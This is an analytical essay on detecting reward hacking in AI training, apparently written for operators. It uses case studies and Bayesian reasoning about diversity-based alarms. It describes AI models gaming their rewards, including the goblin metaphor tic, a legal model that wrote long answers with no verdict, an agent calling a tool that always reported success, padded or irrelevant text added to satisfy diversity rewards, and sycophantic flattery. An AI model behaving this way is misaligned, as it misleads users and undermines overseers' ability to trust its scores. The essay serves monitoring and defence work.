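OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models developed a habit, over several releases, of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its outputs for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's outputs and "gremlin" 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

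A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities, which users could select to add instructions to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

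OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The Nerdy instructions explained part of the gap, but mentions of goblins were also becoming more common from one release to the next, so the company suspected its training. It had trained the model to follow personality instructions, using a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Using Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

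The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy personality, but goblins were also spreading in responses without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in each. It concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes a loop in which the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever they contain. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 included many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

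OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning such creatures. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction became public because OpenAI had posted Codex's instructions online with its code.

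### Whether the goblins were exploitation

The audit is good evidence of an error in the proxy because it compared outputs for the same task. But outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness. Replacing each goblin with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would distinguish between the two explanations. The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favored creatures and gives little indication of how strongly it favored them.

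The decline in goblins after March is poor evidence that the model itself changed. The Nerdy setting had produced two thirds of them, so retiring it would have removed about that share even with an identical model, provided that Nerdy users then got ordinary responses. An operator could easily mistake this change in which settings people used for a successful repair.

Mentions of goblins that scored well without helping anyone count as proxy exploitation. Whether the system was over-optimized is less clear, because OpenAI reports no fall in answer quality or user satisfaction. It says some people find the habit delightful and others find it annoying.

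OpenAI does not report a general measure of diversity, and such a measure probably would not have revealed the problem. Like the angry tweets, goblins were rare at first, so entropy would have risen as they spread. If the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 0.1% to 0.275%, the entropy of responses sorted by whether they mentioned goblins would have risen only from 0.011 to 0.027 bits.

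Measuring how much outputs depend on inputs would also have misled the operator. A response that mentions a goblin has a 66.7% chance of having come from the Nerdy setting, compared with 2.5% for responses overall, so the habit made outputs slightly more informative about their inputs, as specialization does. Some Nerdy users may have wanted goblins, but people who had chosen other settings got them too.

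A small set of generic test prompts also did not reveal the habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a blog post from late April 2026, describes asking five GPT models several short questions, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence against reward training as the cause, a conclusion that OpenAI's audit contradicts.

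These tests were poorly suited to detecting the habit, which appeared mainly in metaphors and under one personality. Even with the right personality, ten responses would probably have been too few. If 0.1% of all responses contained a goblin, and two thirds of those came from the Nerdy personality, about 2.7% of Nerdy responses would contain one, and a sample of ten would have only a 24% chance of including any. One reader of the post, whose settings asked for a wry sense of humor, reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation. A frozen probe set should therefore include the personalities and custom instructions that people use.

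In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the context calls for. They argue that a raw count cannot identify one, because technical terms need repetition and reassurance may suit a personal confession. The count must be compared with writing that has a similar purpose and audience. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so it is hard to know how common cases like the goblins are.

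The same review includes a warning for operators who build on another company's model. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeats itself less, but kept the same model name in its API. A customer tracking the diversity of the model's outputs might have seen a sudden change without having altered anything.

Habitual validation matters more than a verbal tic such as mentioning goblins. Wu and colleagues describe experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people less willing to repair conflicts with others and more convinced that they were right. Participants still rated the validating assistants higher, so a service that learned from those ratings would be rewarding harmful advice. Counting phrases of praise would not show how often the praise was undeserved, because that requires checking what the model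 endorsed against the facts of each case.

### Similar answers within and between models

The goblins came from one company's training, but models from different companies also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (revised October 2026), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. To test similarity, they took 100 of these queries and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

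Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query, picked out the 50 most alike and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if every model's answers were distinct from the others'. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers carried no trace of which model wrote them. An average of eight indicates some overlap between models, but nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

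The revised paper makes more cautious claims than the original. It describes the two groups of time metaphors as regions in a two-dimensional picture, and it acknowledges that comparing answers with unrelated answers gives only a sense of scale.

The study compares models at one time, so it doesn't establish a sustained fall in variety. Schaeffer and colleagues later measured similarity within each of 15 more recent models and got an average of 0.805, close to the earlier result. They used different prompts, so this is only rough evidence that the level has stayed about the same.

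Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could be pushing models toward the same answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers. Reward models and language models acting as judges tracked the average human rating less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, training against it will favor the higher-scoring answer even though people don't prefer it.

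Part of the drop in agreement, however, is a statistical effect. If true quality and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the errors are no larger. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation because it makes the average of 25 ratings less precise. The finding therefore doesn't establish that reward models judge these answers less accurately than others. But the risk remains, because differences in score influence training even when they are only errors.

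### Shared data, shared taste or a faulty reward

Jiang and colleagues do not establish what causes the similarity, but they suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text from one another's models. Such explanations fit most of the evidence at least as well as proxy exploitation does.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, so a model that has learned how people write should make the comparison often. They found a river in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models in the original study. Whether people would use the comparison less often is unknown. They tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

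The Olmo 3 results of Karouzos and colleagues pointed to training data as a cause. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that a model's outputs become less varied in meaning as supervised fine-tuning uses more examples and as the model fits those examples more closely.

Shared taste is harder to separate from exploitation. If raters everywhere have the same taste for familiar text, chatbots from different companies will converge. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether readers benefit from the familiar answer. Raters usually see only a few answers, so they may like the river metaphor without knowing that everyone else is getting it too. In a better test, people would read several answers that use the river metaphor before choosing between it and a rarer one.

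Models can still give the rarer answers when the request is worded differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for a metaphor on 12 topics with 15 models. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, which measures how many directions their embeddings vary in, from 43.7 to 120.2. Under the most successful wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

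A new system prompt can therefore nearly triple one diversity score without adding many ideas, so operators who chart the score should mark every change to the prompt as well as every new model. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not establish whether the more varied metaphors were any good.

### Repeated emotional arcs and openings

Stories with different wording and subjects can still follow the same course. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines variety in stories' emotional arcs and openings. Both became less varied even in models whose training included techniques for preserving diversity. According to the paper, researchers had judged those techniques by differences in wording or embeddings, which can miss similarities in arcs and openings.

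The paper tentatively attributes the repeated story arcs to training that exploits and amplifies implicit signals in people's preferences. For example, if raters slightly prefer stories that end in reconciliation, a model may learn to end every story that way. This would link narrowing in text directly to an error in the proxy, but readers may simply like reconciliation. One could test this by giving readers equally well-written stories with common and rare arcs and comparing their ratings with the reward model's scores. Until someone does, the repeated arcs are better evidence that outputs have narrowed than that training has exploited an error in the proxy.

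An operator of a writing assistant could monitor the same two features by having a model label each story's arc and opening, then tracking the share of stories with each label. This would be particularly useful after adding a diversity technique.

### Image models trained on a single score

Image generators provide more direct evidence that falling diversity and falling quality can occur together. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one proxy at a time, then scored its images with measures they had not trained it on. One proxy was GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. These experiments took place in training, not in a deployed service.

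The table gives the main results for that proxy. HPSv3 is a model that predicts which images people will prefer, and CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diversity is the average embedding distance between images for the same prompt.

| Version | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Reward only | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
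| Reward with KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

Training on the reward alone gave a nearly perfect proxy score, but the images became noisy and less varied, with blurred backgrounds. A second proxy, which checked whether the image contained the requested text, led to the same problem. Its score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 8.11 and diversity fell from 21.8 to 18.2.

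Diversity was a fairly good guide to quality across all the versions He and colleagues compared. Its rank correlation with HPSv3, a proxy for people's preferences that may have its own errors, was 0.77 across six versions in the GenEval test and 0.86 across seven in the text test. This is some of the best evidence for treating narrowing as a warning sign. But most of the versions are variants of one method, and the scores come from the end of training, so they do not show whether diversity fell before quality did. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, also find that images become more alike in the later stages of reward training.

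CLIPScore would have been a poor check. In the GenEval run, it rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4, while HPSv3 fell by almost a third. An image can match its prompt and still be ugly, so an operator who chose CLIPScore as the independent measure would have concluded that the narrowing was harmless.

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, penalizes only the images whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other reward models. These make up about 10% of each training batch. GARDO also periodically updates the reference model that the penalty measures distance from, and gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group. This weighting raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0 and HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27.

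The full method ended with more diversity than the original model but a lower HPSv3 score. Because the method rewards diversity directly, an operator who adopts it needs another warning sign, such as the gap between the proxy's scores and those of a reward model not used in training.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Exploitation can also replace one dominant pattern with another. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Instructed to end each response with a line giving its answer, the model did so in 90.0% of responses before training but only 10.9% afterwards. Overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

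Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under the reward. But the proof assumes that the answer line has no effect on citations, jargon or length, so a long essay that ends with an answer would score just as well. The proof therefore shows only that the reward tolerates abstention.

A simpler explanation is that the length limit cut off the model's answers. The model could write at most 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which would not fit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so an answer at the end would often have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned preference for not answering, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. The model was exploiting the reward for length in either case.

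Whether the model's outputs narrowed depends on what is measured. If responses are grouped by whether they have an answer line, entropy rises only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50 bits, because the common group became rare and the rare one common. If "yes", "no" and no answer are counted as three groups, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.61 bits. Response length clearly became more uniform. The published margins of error imply that its standard deviation fell from about 61 words to 24.

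Sahoo and Shenk did not measure the diversity of the responses' content, and the citations are mixed evidence of it. In a separate set of 84 questions, the number of different case names rose from two to eight, but one name, *Boxx v. Long*, accounted for five of the twelve mentions. The model had settled on a form, a long legal discussion without a verdict, rather than on a single response, and its content may have varied a good deal within that form. The experiment also covers only one model and one training run.

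The researchers built a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, but they based it on the same features as the reward, and it depended almost entirely on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, after which it barely differed between responses. Counting answer lines would have been easier, and much more informative because the reward did not depend on them.

### Counting patterns by segment

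Measuring general diversity worked best for the image models, where optimization degraded much of the output. It would have been nearly useless for detecting the goblins, which were rare, and unreliable for the legal model, whose dominant pattern changed. Counting particular patterns would have detected both problems, but few operators would think to count goblins in advance.

An operator can compare the frequency of every word and common phrase with its frequency in the previous release, using the same mix of requests and settings, rather than guess which words to check. If "goblin" appeared 1,000 times in a million responses from the old release and 2,750 times in a million from the new one, the increase would be far more than chance would explain, even after allowing for tests on 100,000 other words. Some increases will be harmless, so someone has to read examples. The operator can then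 repeat OpenAI's audit for the suspicious words and check whether the reward favors outputs that contain them.

The comparison should also cover each major setting separately. If 2.7% of Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, a random sample of 10,000 ChatGPT responses would include about 250 Nerdy ones, of which about seven would mention goblins. In a sample of 10,000 Nerdy responses, about 270 would mention them. Sampling equally from each personality would have made the source much easier to find. The same applies to languages, products and customers with a small share of total traffic.

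Word counts miss patterns that have no fixed wording, such as emotional arcs, and they become less reliable once developers act on them. Telling a model not to mention goblins may not reduce its overall tendency to mention whimsical creatures, and it could mention badgers instead. After such a fix, the operator should count mentions of all such creatures together and check whether the reward still favors them.

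## What a narrowing alarm is worth

A service that tracks several diversity measures and the frequency of every common phrase will raise many alarms, and most will probably have harmless causes, such as the removal of bad outputs. The operator needs to know how much an alarm should raise the estimated probability that the system is exploiting its proxy. Bayes' rule applies here, as it does when a patient tests positive for a rare disease.

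### Sensitivity, false alarms and odds

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of exploiting systems in which it goes off. Its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy systems in which it goes off. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false-alarm rate

The prior odds are the odds of exploitation before anyone looks at the alarm. A probability of 5%, for example, is odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule,

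odds after the alarm = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a fall in diversity sets off the alarm in 60% of exploiting systems and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an alarm raises the odds that a system is exploiting from 1:19 to 2:19, and the probability from 5% to 9.5%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would bring that probability only to 15%, while halving the false-alarm rate would bring it to 17%. An operator therefore often gains more by ruling out innocent causes than by making the alarm more sensitive.

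A month without an alarm also has a likelihood ratio, which is (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate). Here it is 0.57, so the probability falls only from 5% to 2.9%.

### A warning model for small language models

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) reports enough figures to derive a likelihood ratio for an alarm that uses diversity as one of its inputs. The study trained language models about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and compared their answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, giving 1,920 transitions from one answer to the next. A transition counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while Claude's rating fell, which happened in 127 cases (6.6%).

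A logistic regression was then used to predict these cases from measurements taken before each transition. The measurements were the reward, the scores of two judges and their disagreement, the reward model's uncertainty, the drift from the original model, and the answer's length, lexical diversity and repetition. The regression had an ROC-AUC of 0.821, so a randomly chosen case of hacking had an 82% chance of a higher warning score than a randomly chosen case without hacking. Its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.789, and its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 0.167.

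The test set was 30% of the transitions, or 576, so these figures imply the following counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking followed | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| No reward hacking followed | 150 | 388 | 538 |

The false-alarm rate is 150/538, or about 28%, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.8. An alarm raised the odds from 1:14 to 1:5. A second version of the model, built from many decision trees, apparently raised only 17 alarms, of which four were right, for a likelihood ratio of about 4.4, but it missed 34 of the 38 cases.

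It is unclear how much of this came from the diversity measures, because Abahana did not test the model without them. Their weights in the regression were moderate and inconsistent. More hacking followed answers with a larger share of distinct words (+0.45) and less repetition (−0.34), the opposite of what narrowing would predict, but it also followed answers with a smaller share of distinct word pairs (−0.29). These measures overlap, so their separate weights mean little. They also describe variety within a single answer, so a model that gave everyone the same richly worded answer would score well on all of them.

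Claude's earlier rating had the largest weight, 0.96, and low earlier rewards also predicted hacking. Chance alone could produce both results, because an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low reward by a higher one. A transition counted as hacking only if the rating fell and the reward rose, so some of the model's success may come from predicting noise.

The test was also easier than a live service would be. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data, and 38 of the 64 prompts led to hacking repeatedly. More than a quarter of the transitions came from comparison settings without hacking, which may have been easy to recognize. A likelihood ratio of 2.8 is therefore probably optimistic for a new system. The result is more useful for deciding what to review, which is how Abahana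 recommends using such alarms, because the alarms covered 31% of the test transitions but 79% of the hacking.

### Testing the judge as well as the outputs

A much higher likelihood ratio is possible with better evidence. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, combine three detectors. The first rewrites an output five times with different formatting but the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and five times with paraphrased or condensed content in the same format. It then compares the average drops in the judge's score:

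G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

A value of G above 0.6 suggests that the score comes from formatting. For one legitimate summary, changing the format lowered the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so G was 0.35. For a summary that exploited the judge, changing the format lowered the score by 0.31, while changing the content raised it.

The second detector measures the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, which directly tests whether the proxy still tracks the true objective. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The third detector checks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

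On 1,200 examples labeled by people, the combination had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, although other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2%. The false-alarm rate is 5.1% or 6.2%, depending on the table. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 12 to 15, several times that of Abahana's model.

Precision exaggerates the difference between the two, because about 17% of the examples in the stress-test study involved exploitation. At Abahana's base rate of 6.6%, a likelihood ratio of 13 would give a precision of only 48%. The tasks also differ, since the stress test examines existing outputs while Abahana's model predicts what will happen next.

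The better result depends on human ratings, which operators usually lack. Akter and colleagues treat human audits as optional after an initial calibration, but updating a correlation with human ratings requires new ratings. They also report that the tracker gave its warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline. That lead time is doubtful, because in their main example the tracker went off at the third and fourth checkpoints, and their protocol reserves the first five for calibration.

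Neither study measured variety across outputs, so neither gives a likelihood ratio for narrowing itself. The closest evidence is from the stress-test study, where a simple baseline that looked for bullets and headers had a precision of 55.8% and a recall of 57.2%, implying a likelihood ratio of about 6. That is respectable for such a simple method, but the researchers already knew that the judges favored this kind of formatting.

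### Where narrowing gives a true alarm

Narrowing should be easiest to detect when an exploit takes over most of a system's behavior. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that made slides by calling software tools. Each successful call earned a small bonus, and the tool for reviewing the slides always reported success, so the agent eventually called almost nothing else while its training reward kept improving. A count of tool calls would have shown the narrowing clearly, but the variance of the reward would not have. The researchers first took high variance for healthy diversity, then found that it came from leftovers of the original model's behavior.

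*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found a similar combination in models trained to reason: the reward rose quickly, the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. In other cases repetition changes little. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the repetition score was 11.51 for the original model and 13.58 for one that exploited its judge. The exploiting method also led to stray symbols mid-story, which would make the vocabulary look more varied.

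A narrowing alarm can still catch a collapse that quality checks on individual outputs can miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model may score well, so the collapse is visible only across many outputs.

### Flattery tailored to each user

An alarm for narrowing outputs could miss sycophancy like that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Flattering answers can differ as much as the users do, because a model might praise a baker's bakery and a novelist's novel. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and memory would also make it more personal.

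Sorting answers by whether they validate or challenge the user would help. The operator should then chart the share of validating answers rather than the entropy, because, as with the angry tweets, entropy could rise if validating answers started out uncommon.

Comparing the proxy with other evidence would have been difficult too. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The only contrary evidence came from some expert testers who were uneasy, though more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

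*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends keeping independent evidence of quality and deciding in advance what to do when it conflicts with the score. The testers' opinion was evidence of this kind, but there was no agreement that it could stop a launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

Human ratings are only a partial solution. In the stress-test study, the formatting test caught 11.7% of 150 constructed examples of sycophantic agreement, while the correlation tracker caught 67.1%. But the tracker works only if the raters see through the flattery. Users who enjoy it will give high ratings, and the correlation may even improve, so the ratings should come from people the answer does not flatter.

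An alarm would also have had to be fast, because the fault was clear three days after the rollout began. A weekly diversity chart would have had at most one new reading before OpenAI acted. ChatGPT produced enough outputs for hourly readings, since 500 million people used it each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Exploits confined to a few inputs

Averages can hide an exploit that affects only some requests. Suppose an exploit reduces within-input entropy from 3 bits to 0 on 1% of inputs. The overall average falls by only 0.03 bits, which is easy to mistake for noise, but a separate chart for those inputs would show the full 3-bit drop. Template collapse may not show up even on that chart, because within-input entropy stays high.

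In 3 of Abahana's 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking even though some individual prompts did. During one stretch of the most aggressive training run, the average reward fell and the average judge score rose, which is the opposite of reward hacking, but 12 of the 64 prompts still met the definition of reward hacking. In a tax-advice example from another run, the reward rose slightly while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2. The later answer recommended products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't appear to exist.

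Some of these local cases are probably noise, since the study counted even tiny changes in score. Requiring a change of at least 0.2 reduced the total from 127 to 86. A single prompt whose score moves the wrong way is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if scores for the same kind of request get worse over several releases.

### Systems rewarded for diversity

A narrowing alarm is of little use if diversity is part of the reward. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for answering grade-school math problems correctly and for giving answers that differed from one another. The correctness check looked only at the final answer, so the model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text. In one case, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then moved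 on to an unrelated question about powers of 5.

The researchers tried to fix this by reducing the diversity reward for responses that were unlike the prompt. The model then added text superficially related to the prompt. For example, after calculating the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The exploit disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer.

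A model can also satisfy a diversity reward with very few patterns. In another test, the model made 100 recommendations of a city to visit. After training on quality alone, it chose Tokyo 97 times. With an added reward for the average distance between answers, it chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. Two clusters that lie far apart are enough for a high average distance. The researchers' preferred measure is the determinant of the table of similarities, which is close to zero when any answers nearly duplicate one another. With that measure as the reward, the model named 11 cities, though Budapest still made up 45 answers. The effective number of cities was 1.1 with quality alone, 3.0 with average distance and 4.6 with the determinant.

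Even the better measure became harmful when given too much weight. In one setting for general instructions, the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44 while the share of distinct words doubled from 0.28 to 0.57, so an alarm for falling diversity would not have gone off.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a diagnostic measure becomes a target when developers use it to stop training or add it to the training objective. A company that releases only models that pass its diversity check also turns that check into a target, though more slowly. It is sensible to keep at least one measure out of training and launch decisions and use it only to start investigations.

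### Setting the alarm

An alarm needs a baseline, which is each measure's normal level and variation during a period when independent checks found the system healthy. The correlation tracker, for instance, goes off when the fall exceeds the baseline average by two standard deviations. Each type of input needs its own baseline. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that reward statistics for an image model differed so much between prompts that no simple threshold was reliable when the prompts kept changing.

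The baseline should stay fixed, because one that moves with the system can hide a slow decline. Suppose entropy falls by 0.02 bits a week and normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits. Compared with the average of the previous four weeks, each reading is 0.05 bits low, or one standard deviation, so the alarm probably doesn't go off most weeks. Compared with a fixed baseline, the reading after 20 weeks is 0.4 bits low, or eight standard deviations. The operator still has to adjust for changes in traffic and set a new baseline after an intended change to the product.

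Akter and colleagues' method missed a simulated recommender that gradually shifted toward clickbait, because its divergence score of 0.24 never reached the threshold of 0.30. Gradual drift accounted for 22% of the 50 misses they reviewed. They also tested an adaptive threshold that flags the top tenth of recent exploitation scores, and it worked about as well as a fixed one. In a live service, though, it would flag roughly a tenth of cases no matter how corrupted the system was.

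Requiring the fall to persist reduces false alarms. If a measure is normally distributed, a reading at least two standard deviations below the baseline occurs by chance 2.3% of the time. Three independent readings in a row would almost never all be that low by chance. But neighboring readings tend to move together. If each false low reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance that three given consecutive readings are all falsely low is 0.6%. In a busy service, the readings can be hours apart, provided the operator compares each one with the baseline for the same time of day.

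Checking many segments creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Five measures in each of 20 segments make 100 readings a week. If each has a 2.3% false-alarm rate, at least one false alarm is likely every week, with a 90% chance if the readings are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of readings, so keeping the weekly risk at about 1% would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per reading, or a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations below normal. This makes the alarm much less sensitive. A true fall of three standard deviations would set off the original alarm 84% of the time but the corrected one only 24%.

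The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the readings by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where m is the number of readings and q is the tolerable share of alarms that are false. The first k readings then count as alarms. With 100 readings and q at 10%, a lone alarm needs a p-value of at most 0.001, but ten readings can all count as alarms if none has a p-value above 0.01. This makes the procedure well suited to detecting an exploit that affects several segments at once.

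### A joint rule

Narrowing becomes more informative in combination with other evidence. A reasonable rule requires three things over the same period:

- diversity has fallen persistently, after adjustment for the traffic mix;
- the proxy has risen;
- an independent measure of quality is flat or falling, especially for the patterns that gained share.

The second condition helps to exclude failures in which the system has stopped learning. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* separates these from reward-driven failures. In an entropy collapse, outputs become identical and the reward stops varying, whereas in reward hacking the reward stays level or rises while the outputs turn into nonsense. The third condition helps to exclude real improvements.

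*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar rule to date the start of exploitation. Both the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted shortcut must cross a threshold. A live operator has no clean score, so the researchers also tested detectors given only the prompts, outputs, rubrics and biased scores. Two monitors that judged each training step separately missed the exploitation in three of six runs, and giving one of them the score did not help. An AI agent that compared early outputs with late ones detected it in all six, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't measure false alarms.

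The following invented numbers show what a joint rule might achieve. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 are exploiting their proxy and 950 are healthy:

| Conditions met | Exploiting | Healthy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 50 | 950 | 1 | 5% |
| Diversity has fallen | 30 | 285 | 2.0 | 9.5% |
| Diversity has fallen and the proxy has risen | 28 | 228 | 2.3 | 11% |
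| All three | 21 | 57 | 7.0 | 27% |

The rising proxy adds little evidence, since a system that optimizes its proxy usually raises it whether or not anything is wrong. The independent measure provides the most evidence. Narrowing is still useful as an easy first step, because it reduces the number of systems that need independent checks from 1,000 to 315. But checking only those misses 20 of the 50 systems that are exploiting their proxy, so some checks should go to randomly chosen systems where no alarm has gone off.

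Multiplying likelihood ratios measured separately would overstate the joint ratio here, because the signals are correlated in healthy systems. A faulty release, for example, can reduce both diversity and quality without any error in the proxy. Suppose that among all 1,000 systems, the independent measure is flat or falling in 70% of exploiting systems and 14% of healthy ones, a ratio of 5, and the proxy rises in 90% of exploiting systems and 80% of healthy ones, a ratio of 1.125. Multiplying these by the ratio of 2 for narrowing gives 11.25, and a probability of 37% instead of 27%.

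Using several diversity measures makes this mistake worse. If entropy, the Vendi Score and coverage each have a likelihood ratio of 2 but always fall together, three alarms provide no more evidence of exploitation than one. Multiplying the ratios would give a combined ratio of 8 and a 30% probability of exploitation, when the correct probability is still 9.5%. Agreement among the measures makes it more certain that the outputs have narrowed, but it doesn't make exploitation a more likely cause.

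An operator can estimate how well the alarm works by replaying it on past releases whose problems are known, or by training test models on copies of the reward with and without planted biases. These estimates will be rough. If the alarm detects 12 of 20 planted exploits, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 36% to 81%. Planted exploits may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In the experiments with planted biases, models generally started exploiting a shortcut earlier when it already tended to appear in good answers. Natural exploits of this kind would be especially hard to distinguish from improvement at first.

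The prior odds should reflect what the company has recently changed. If the prior probability of exploitation is 5%, exploitation is still less likely than not after the joint alarm. If the company has just added a reward signal based on users' ratings and puts the prior at 30%, the same alarm raises the probability to 75%. The first result may justify a randomized experiment, and the second may justify pausing further updates while the experiment runs.

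## Randomized exploration traffic as a test

A narrowed system's own logs usually aren't enough to determine whether it is exploiting its proxy, because they contain few recent outcomes for the outputs it has stopped producing. If a news site stopped using summary headlines in March, its June logs can't be used to work out how June's readers would have responded to them. A few remaining summaries wouldn't help much, because the system probably kept them for the stories where it predicted they would do well.

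In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of selection distorts results. They used data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, which had sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. They compared random and ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 people and the same 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the algorithm had chosen it and 13% when it was drawn at random. Nearly three quarters of the gap arose because people watched the same videos for longer when the algorithm had chosen who saw them and when. The rest arose because the algorithm showed some videos more often than others.

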